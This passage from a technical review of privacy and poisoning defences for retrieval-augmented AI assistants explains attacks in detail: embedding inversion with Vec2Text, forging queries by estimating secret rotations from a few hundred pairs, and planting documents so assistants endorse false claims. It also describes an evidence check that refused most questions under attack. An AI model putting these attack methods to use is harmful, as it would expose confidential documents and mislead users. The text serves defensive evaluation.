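Adding a filter for documents the user had no right to read reduced recovery to 22.5%, the lowest of any combination tested on this model. The guard itself did little harm to ordinary use in a related test on four models, where it removed something from 7–17% of ordinary answers and barely changed their accuracy scores. It works well for enforcing a ban on quotation, but not for keeping a number secret.

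### What stronger filtering costs

Redaction removes names, telephone numbers and other identifiers from the passages or the answer. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which replacing identifying details reduced the share of relevant passages found by up to 35%. A more selective method still leaked identifiers at a rate of 0.17 on medical dialogues and 0.33 on company emails. One filter blocked extraction prompts in English but let 7.5% through in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili.

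A system can also limit what the model reads. With a distance threshold, the search returns a passage only if its embedding is close enough to the query's. Another option is to have a separate model summarise the passages first, keeping only what is relevant to the question. Zeng and colleagues tested both on medical dialogues and measured answer quality with ROUGE-L:

| Defence | Answer quality | Targeted items extracted, before and after |
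|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | – |
| Distance threshold of 0.4 | 0.36 | 122 → 73 |
| Distance threshold of 0.2 | 0.27 | 122 → 0 |
| Summary of the passages | 0.13 | 89 → 42 |
| No retrieval at all | 0.10 | – |

Liu and colleagues attribute the fall in quality from 0.39 to 0.13 to distance thresholding, but in the original results it came from summarising. Summaries reduced quality almost to the level of a system with no documents and still let through nearly half of the targeted items. The strict distance threshold preserved much more quality and let through far fewer targeted items.

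The threshold may reduce answer quality more in other systems. The test questions came from the same collection as the stored dialogues, so they probably resembled those dialogues more closely than an employee's short question resembles a handbook page. A threshold also can't stop a user who already knows enough about a secret document to write a query close to it. These tests used a small 2023 model, so the figures are more useful for comparing the defences than for predicting a current assistant's quality.

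### Differential privacy and the meaning of epsilon

Differential privacy limits how much any one document can affect what the system outputs. The system adds randomness, for instance when it chooses each word. Let *A* be the randomised system, and let *D* and *D′* be two corpora that differ in a single document. For every set *S* of possible outputs, the system must satisfy

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S].$$

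The privacy guarantee gets stronger as ε (epsilon) gets smaller. At ε = 0, each output would be as likely with the document as without it, so the outputs would reveal nothing about the document.

This also limits membership inference. If an attacker starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a letter is in the corpus, the output can raise that belief to at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

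This limit is about 52% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 99.995% for ε = 10. A real attacker may fall well short of it, but at ε = 10 the guarantee alone gives almost no protection against membership inference.

Each answer uses up some of the privacy budget. By the simplest accounting, 100 answers with ε = 0.1 each add up to ε = 10. Liu and colleagues describe Private-RAG, a system that answers hundreds of queries at a total ε of about 10, where simple accounting would give about 1,000. It tracks each document's use separately and permanently stops retrieving a document once its budget runs out. In a company, the finance handbook might be among the first documents to become unavailable because so many people ask about it.

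How much differential privacy degrades a system's output varies widely. In one design that Liu and colleagues cite, the model's text broke down when ε was between 0.01 and 0.05. Another design applied differential privacy when building the stored collection, which reduced the accuracy of membership inference from 70% to 54% and lowered task accuracy by 2.6%.

Differential privacy suits questions about patterns across many documents, such as which side effects patients often report. It conflicts with looking up a fact that only one document contains. If only the handbook gives the new Norwegian allowance of 750 kroner, a useful assistant must answer differently when the handbook is missing, but a small ε requires the probability of each answer to stay nearly the same.

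### Rebuilding text from an embedding

An embedding looks like a meaningless list of numbers, but it has to preserve much of a text's meaning for the search to work. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) presents Vec2Text, a method for turning an embedding back into text:

1. A trained model guesses a text from the embedding.
2. The attacker embeds the guess with the same embedding model and compares the result with the target.
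3. The trained model revises the text to reduce the difference.
4. The process repeats, and one version of the search accepts a revision only if its embedding is closer to the target.

The paper measures success with BLEU, a 0-to-100 score based on matching word sequences. Vec2Text scored 95.5 on questions averaging 16 tokens, 59.6 on passages of about 72 tokens, and 14.5 on news texts of 128 tokens. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeated the tests and got a similar 58.1 on the 72-token passages but only 7.9 on the news texts.

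Chunks in a real system are often even longer, so an attacker would usually recover only fragments. Fragments can still reveal personal information, such as the surnames that Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered from deleted vectors. A vector store should therefore have the same access rules, encryption and backup controls as the documents it represents.

To measure a leak from stored vectors, a tester has to score how closely the reconstructed text matches the original document, then compare that score with the one random vectors achieve. Fluent text alone doesn't prove a leak. In *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhou, Feng and Yang (2025) fed fully encrypted vectors to a language model and got grammatical text unrelated to the originals, and random vectors also produced grammatical text.

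### What an encrypted store still shows its host

Ordinary encryption at rest protects the data on a stolen disk or backup if the thief doesn't also have the key. But the server normally has to decrypt the vectors to search them, so whoever controls the running server can read them. That may be acceptable when a company runs its own server, but encryption at rest doesn't protect the vectors from a dishonest host.

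Distance-preserving encryption lets a host search without decrypting. Ye, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption*, multiply each embedding *e* by a secret number *s* and add a small random vector λ:

$$e'=s\,e+\lambda,\qquad \lVert\lambda\rVert<\tfrac{3}{8}s\beta.$$

They encrypt queries the same way but with less noise. If one document is closer to the query than another by more than β, it is still closer after encryption. The noise can change the order of documents whose distances differ by less than β.

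Encryption reduced Vec2Text's BLEU score from 83.0 to 12.4. Its word-overlap score fell less, from 0.95 to 0.49, so the attacker may still learn what a document is about. The researchers report no test with an inverter trained on encrypted vectors, which would be a fairer measure of the protection.

Their settings, *s* = 3 and β = 0.2, give another reason for caution. If the original embeddings have length one, the host can estimate *s* from the length of the encrypted vectors and divide by it. The remaining noise then has a length below 0.075, so the result has a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 with the original. The distance between any two stored documents also changes by less than 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 2, so the host could still see roughly which documents resemble each other.

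Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result. *PRAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to search 100,000 items while keeping both documents and queries encrypted. A search took under 1.29 seconds when the server did the ranking alone, and about 7.91 seconds when the user's device helped. The two versions found 72% and 74% of the relevant items, respectively.

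The server in such a system can still see which encrypted entries a search visits. Liu and colleagues report that when PRAG hid these paths, an observer could reconstruct 6.8% of the links between documents, down from 18.3%.

Trusted hardware performs the search in a protected part of a processor that the host's other software isn't supposed to read. The PRAG paper notes that this greatly reduces exposure during computation but requires trust in the hardware. Encryption and trusted hardware compare as follows:

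| Method | What the host can still observe during a search | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption at rest | Documents, vectors and queries | Very little |
| Distance-preserving encryption | Approximate distances and which records the search returns | Some accuracy, and uncertain protection |
| Homomorphic encryption | Timing and, unless hidden, which entries the search visits | Slow searches and missed results |
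| Trusted hardware | Traffic entering and leaving the protected area, and possibly memory access patterns | Special hardware and trust in its maker |

The language model normally needs readable text, however the search is protected. If the user's device decrypts the passages and sends them to a hosted model, the provider receives both the question and the passages. The answer can also quote a confidential document, so encrypted search does not stop a permitted user from copying the corpus.

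### Permissions built into the embeddings

Some recent designs try to protect the vectors and enforce permissions together. They give each access policy, such as "finance staff" or "directors", its own secret transformation. A trusted server applies this transformation to the policy's documents and to queries from people authorised under that policy. The untrusted database stores only the transformed vectors, and an ordinary similarity search should then find only documents under the same policy as the query.

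In *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, Nouyep, Puys and Salva describe two ingredients of such transformations. One is a rotation $R_p$, which turns all the embeddings under policy *p* without changing the angles between them. The other is an anchor $a_p$, a list of extra numbers shared by every vector under the policy. If *M* is the anchor's scale, an embedding *e* becomes

$$u_p(e)=[\,R_pe\,;\;M a_p\,].$$

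Suppose that all embeddings and anchors have length one and that anchors for different policies are at right angles. For a query *q* and a document *e* under the same policy, the rotation cancels out and the anchors add $M^2$. Under different policies, the anchors add nothing. Each transformed vector has a squared length of $1+M^2$, so the cosine similarities are

$$\text{same}=\frac{q\cdot e+M^2}{1+M^2},\qquad \text{different}=\frac{R_pq\cdot R_{p'}e}{1+M^2}.$$

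The product of two vectors of length one lies between −1 and 1. The worst match under the same policy therefore has a numerator of $M^2-1$, while the best match under a different policy has a numerator of 1. Every permitted document ranks above every forbidden one if

$$M^2-1>1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad M^2>2.$$

With $M^2=3$, for example, permitted documents score at least 0.5 and forbidden ones at most 0.25. For a sales clerk's query, the search would rank even an irrelevant staff document above the board file. The condition guarantees only that permitted documents rank first, so the search must still stop when it runs out of them.

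A very large *M* also makes search less accurate. It shrinks differences in relevance by a factor of $1+M^2$, and eventually they are too small for the computer's numerical precision. When Nouyep and colleagues set *M* to a billion, the value published for one scheme, and used cosine similarity, the search found only 2% of the relevant results.

In a test on 3,600 medical documents under nine policies, every query without protection returned at least one forbidden passage, and about 86% of all returned passages were forbidden. With the transformations and suitable settings, queries returned no forbidden passages. Anchors weren't always necessary, because independent random rotations also make vectors under different policies nearly perpendicular when the embeddings have hundreds of dimensions.

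The transformed vectors hid the originals much less well. The researchers gave an attacker pairs of original embeddings and their transformed versions, and the attacker estimated the transformation by least squares, a standard way of fitting a linear formula to data. They counted an attack as successful when at least eight of the top ten search results matched the correct ones.

| Scheme | Pairs needed to recover embeddings | Pairs needed to forge a query |
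|---|---|---|
| Trans-RAG | 300–400 | 500–1,800 |
| Extra coordinates for each policy | 200–300 | 200–300 |
| Distance-comparison-preserving encryption | 300–400 | 500–1,200 |

Isolation held because it depends only on how vectors under different policies align, which doesn't change when an attacker learns a rotation. Confidentiality requires the rotation to stay secret, but a policy applies the same rotation to every document, so each pair of original and rotated vectors gives the attacker more information about it. In *d* dimensions, *d* independent pairs determine the rotation. Fewer are enough in practice because text embeddings don't vary equally in all directions. For an encoder with 1,024 dimensions, 291 directions contained 90% of the variation.

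Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Trans-RAG*, argued that reconstructing an embedding without the key was computationally infeasible. Their design adds noise and a non-linear function, tanh(0.1*x*)/0.1, which should make the transformation harder to reverse. But the function changes inputs between −1 and 1 by at most about 0.3%, so a linear estimate works well. The noise limited the accuracy of the recovered embeddings but didn't increase the number of pairs the attacker needed.

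This attack requires more access than an ordinary user has. Nouyep and colleagues assume that the attacker colludes with the database's host to get pairs for the forbidden policy. The embedding model is public, so someone who knows a few hundred stored documents and can match them to their transformed vectors could also produce the pairs. The attacker must then submit the forged query directly to the database, bypassing the trusted server.

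The host can learn which documents share a policy without any pairs. A standard clustering program grouped the transformed vectors by policy almost perfectly, because each policy's transformation leaves a recognisable pattern. For example, a host could see that a company has a small, separate group of documents and might guess that they belong to the board.

The researchers suggest that the trusted server authenticate every transformed query, so that the database rejects forged ones. They also suggest changing the keys periodically to limit how many pairs an attacker can collect for any one transformation. Each key change requires transforming all of that policy's vectors again, and it can't protect vectors the attacker has already copied and decoded.

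## How well the defences have been tested

The Trans-RAG paper argued that nobody could feasibly reconstruct an embedding without the key, but other researchers later did so with a few hundred known pairs. Outside researchers have never tested most defences this way. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu and colleagues reviewed 118 papers on defences and had some concern about the independence of the evaluation in 109 of them, because researchers almost always test their own defence against attacks they implemented themselves.

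### What 118 defence papers measured

Liu and colleagues searched three databases up to 17 July 2026 and found 8,978 different records. They screened titles and abstracts, which left 925 candidates, and obtained the full text of 824. A paper qualified only if it changed some part of a retrieval-augmented system and measured the effect on protection or on tracing answers to their sources. This excluded papers that only presented attacks or untested proposals, leaving 112 papers. They then rechecked a sample of 1,200 discarded records and found six more papers.

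Two annotators from a team of 32 coded each paper separately, and a third settled disagreements. They sorted the papers into seven groups by what each mainly measured, such as copied text, blocked retrieval or resistance to poisoning. The two annotators chose the same group 90% of the time. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.867. Kappa was only 0.642 on whether a paper qualified for the collection, so another team might have selected a somewhat different set.

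Of the 118 papers, 108 (92%) report that their defence improved protection, nine report mixed effects and one reports a worse result. Researchers probably publish few of their failures, but the tests were also fairly easy. Only 11 papers let the attacker choose each query after seeing earlier answers, while 51 allowed a single query. These figures somewhat understate how often researchers tested adaptive attacks, because an attacker who plants documents can adapt them without querying the system. Still, only 48 papers received the top rating for adaptive testing.

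Seventy-two papers (61%) report a single figure with no confidence interval, repeated runs or statistical test, and the review rates them as high concern for uncertainty. Most of the papers also use general question-answering sets. Natural Questions appears in 35, HotpotQA in 31 and MS MARCO in 28, while the most common sensitive collection, the Enron emails, appears in 12. Encyclopedia articles contain few secrets, so leakage rates measured on them may be low only because there was little to leak.

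### Many poisoning attacks, few defences at the same point

To review attacks and defences, Xu and colleagues searched five databases for work published between May 2020 and April 2026 and found 17,256 records. A language model screened the titles and abstracts and then the full texts, leaving 552 eligible works. Experts selected 132 that each added something distinct, such as a new mechanism or setting, and found three more by following citations. The final 135 works are 64 attacks, 56 defences and 15 evaluations. The team classified each by the earliest point in the pipeline where its main attack or control acts.

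By this count, 42 attacks begin by poisoning the corpus, but only four defences start at the corpus. Two of them, D-RAG and Proof-Carrying Answers, record where documents come from. The other two, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, trace a bad answer after it appears. Later controls can also stop a poisoned document. RobustRAG, for example, counts as a defence at the generation stage.

The size of the gap depends partly on the counting rules. Liu and colleagues allowed a paper to count at several stages and found that 27 of 118 defences act when the system collects documents, although some of these probably add watermarks to prove theft. Xu and colleagues' experts left out about three-quarters of the eligible works and favoured variety, so several similar admission filters might have contributed only one paper to the count. A count of papers gives a weak experiment the same weight as a thorough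 one, and doesn't show how many companies use a defence. Xu and colleagues say their figures indicate patterns rather than exact measurements.

Xu and colleagues found another gap between what attacks target and what defences address. Of the 64 attacks, 31 aim at future queries or stored records that the attacker doesn't know in advance, but only two of the 56 defences address this kind of target. Eve, for instance, might want to influence every question about jackets, however Bob phrases it. Xu and colleagues classified each defence by the setting it addresses or measures, so the count is better evidence of what researchers have tested than of what the defences can do. D-RAG, for example, is among the other 54, even though a document it rejects can't affect any later question.

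### One name for different events

Liu and colleagues found attack success rate, or a related measure of integrity, in 61 of the papers they reviewed, but its definition varies. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, an attack succeeds if the search returns at least one planted passage. In PoisonedRAG, the model also has to give the attacker's answer. The paper on SEAL-Tag, a defence, uses the same term for the extraction of personal information. A system could therefore have an attack success rate of zero for false answers and still disclose confidential files to any user who requests them.

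Two ways of counting false answers can rank the same defences differently. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared TrustRAG, the defence that clusters passages, with a keyword vote adapted from RobustRAG on 100 questions from Natural Questions, with one planted passage per question. When they counted every answer containing the attacker's text as a success, the attack succeeded 46 times against TrustRAG and 42 times against the keyword vote. When a language model judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim, the attack succeeded 7 times against TrustRAG and 20 times against the keyword vote.

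The difference arises because an answer can mention a false claim in order to reject it. On another dataset, TrustRAG appeared to introduce 20 new failures, but in 14 of them the answer questioned or rejected the planted evidence. The judge model's definite verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 64 of 69 answers, but its verdicts were often uncertain.

### A test plan for one system

Published averages can't show whether a particular company's assistant is safe, because its documents, permissions and users differ from those in the experiments. The operator should test a copy of the real system with invented documents added. The model can't have learned their contents in training, so a correct answer about them must have come from the corpus.

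The tester should know everything about the defences except secrets such as keys, as Xu and colleagues recommend. The test plan should also limit the documents, queries and time the tester can use, and try more than one set of limits, because a detector that catches small attacks can miss larger ones. In Dahal and Xiong's tests on HotpotQA, two detectors each caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that used one planted passage per question, but none of the 96 that used five.

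Each type of attacker needs a separate test. The budgets here are only examples:

| Attacker | Access and budget | Integrity test | Confidentiality test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 100 emails, no view of the answers | Does the assistant repeat a planted claim or take an action nobody requested? | Does an invented secret reach the tester's server? |
| Insider | Staff account, five documents per question, can revise them after seeing answers | Does the assistant endorse a false figure? | Does a file closed to the tester enter the context? |
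| Tenant | Own account, 1,000 queries, can time responses | Can the tester plant an answer that another tenant receives? | Does another tenant's text enter the context or change response times? |
| Permitted user | 1,000 queries, each chosen after the previous answer | Can a query plant false text in the assistant's memory? | How many different passages and hidden facts can the tester collect? |

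The operator should report these results separately, because one confidentiality measure can improve while another stays poor. *Mind the Hook* (2026) compared privacy defences on one fixed system and found that each leakage measure changed mainly when a defence acted on the part of the system that the measure covers. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, for example, a guard that stopped all copying of long passages still let an attacker recover 48% of the hidden facts.

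To measure usefulness, the operator can ask the same questions under the four conditions that Dahal and Xiong use, with the corpus clean or poisoned and the defences on or off. Comparing the two clean conditions shows how much less useful the defences make the system for ordinary users. The operator should count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, since a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

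*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) shows that refusals can make a defence look more effective than it is. The study tested an assistant on 150 questions about UK building rules. One defence checked whether the cited evidence supported the answer. Every configuration with this check refused 69–80% of the questions under attack, and accuracy without an attack fell by up to 74 percentage points. In the main tests, the check never identified a contradiction and only reported that it couldn't confirm the answer.

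The report should also include the false alarm rate, measured at the threshold the operator will use. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) found 12 papers on poisoning filters that omit this figure. The operator should record the typical response time, the slowest 5% of responses, and how long a file stays available after it is deleted or closed.

### What no leaks in 300 attempts can show

Suppose the tester sends 300 independent probes for another tenant's data and none of them leaks. If the true leak rate is *p*, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate that would still produce it 5% of the time satisfies

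$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099.$$

A true leak rate of about 1% is still possible at 95% confidence. If the system receives 10,000 similar queries a day, that rate would mean about 100 leaks a day. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence would take 2,995 probes without a leak.

Arceo and Narsing's tenant experiment had this result, but the better reason to trust their design is that ordinary code applies the same permission rule to every search. The calculation matters more for a control that depends on a model's judgement, because there is no such rule to inspect.

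In Budigi and Sirigiri's simulation of filter bugs, the better filter leaked nothing in 1,000 queries. That result is consistent with a true leak rate of up to 0.3%, which is higher than the 0.2% measured for the other filter.

The probes also have to be independent. If the 300 consist of 30 questions, each worded in ten ways, and the wording never affects the result, the tester has only 30 independent observations. The upper limit then rises from 1% to 9.5%. Dahal and Xiong had a similar problem because their questions shared planted passages in groups of ten. They calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing whole groups at random from their results and recalculating the rates, so that related questions didn't count as separate evidence.

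Even a correct interval applies only to probes like those in the sample. Attackers look for different inputs that get past the defence, as they did in the adaptive attacks on published injection defences. The operator therefore needs both a random sample of probes to estimate a rate and a determined attempt to break the system.

### Why controls need testing together

Suppose three controls each miss 10% of planted documents. It is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that only 0.1% get past all three. But the correct calculation is

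$$P(\text{all miss})=P(M_1)\,P(M_2\mid M_1)\,P(M_3\mid M_1,M_2),$$

where $M_i$ means that control *i* misses the document, and the vertical bar means "given that". If the same documents fool all three controls, the last two probabilities are 1 and the combined miss rate is still 10%. Separate tests can't distinguish these cases.

*TriShieldRAG* screens documents on entry, reranks search results by trust, and compares the answers of three language models. Together, these controls reduced the success rate of the original PoisonedRAG attack from 79% to 1%. The designers then changed how the planted documents were presented but kept the same false claims, and the screening missed all 500 documents. These attacks succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% against a system with no defence.

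The other two controls failed together because both relied on the same retrieved passages. The three language models came from different companies but all read the same poisoned context. In one test, their agreement reached 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1 while nearly 99% of attacks succeeded. The designers conclude that reading each passage separately, as RobustRAG does, provides independence that using different models does not.

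A control's effect can depend on which other controls are active. One researcher tested all eight on-off combinations of three controls and found that they interacted too strongly for him to isolate each one's effect.

The same experiment found a route to the model that none of the three controls covered. The assistant searched both text passages and a graph of facts extracted from the documents, and the descriptions in the graph had no record of their source. When He left a genuine amendment off the list of approved documents, the filter withheld its passages, but the amendment's wording still reached the model through the graph in 14 of 16 measurable cases. Planted text also reached the model through the graph, which a test of the passage filter alone would not have shown.

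Ten controls have 1,024 on-off combinations, too many for most operators to test. Operators can instead attack the complete system, then repeat the attack with one control off at a time, which takes 11 configurations. This shows where protection depends on a single control, though it can miss failures that occur only when two controls fail together.

The operator should also create likely faults on purpose, such as missing permission labels. Liu and colleagues tried this with a system that allowed access to unlabelled documents. When 12.5% of the labels were missing, the models copied long extracts from 9.4–12.5% of the restricted documents. When the system denied access to unlabelled documents, the models copied no long extracts from restricted documents.
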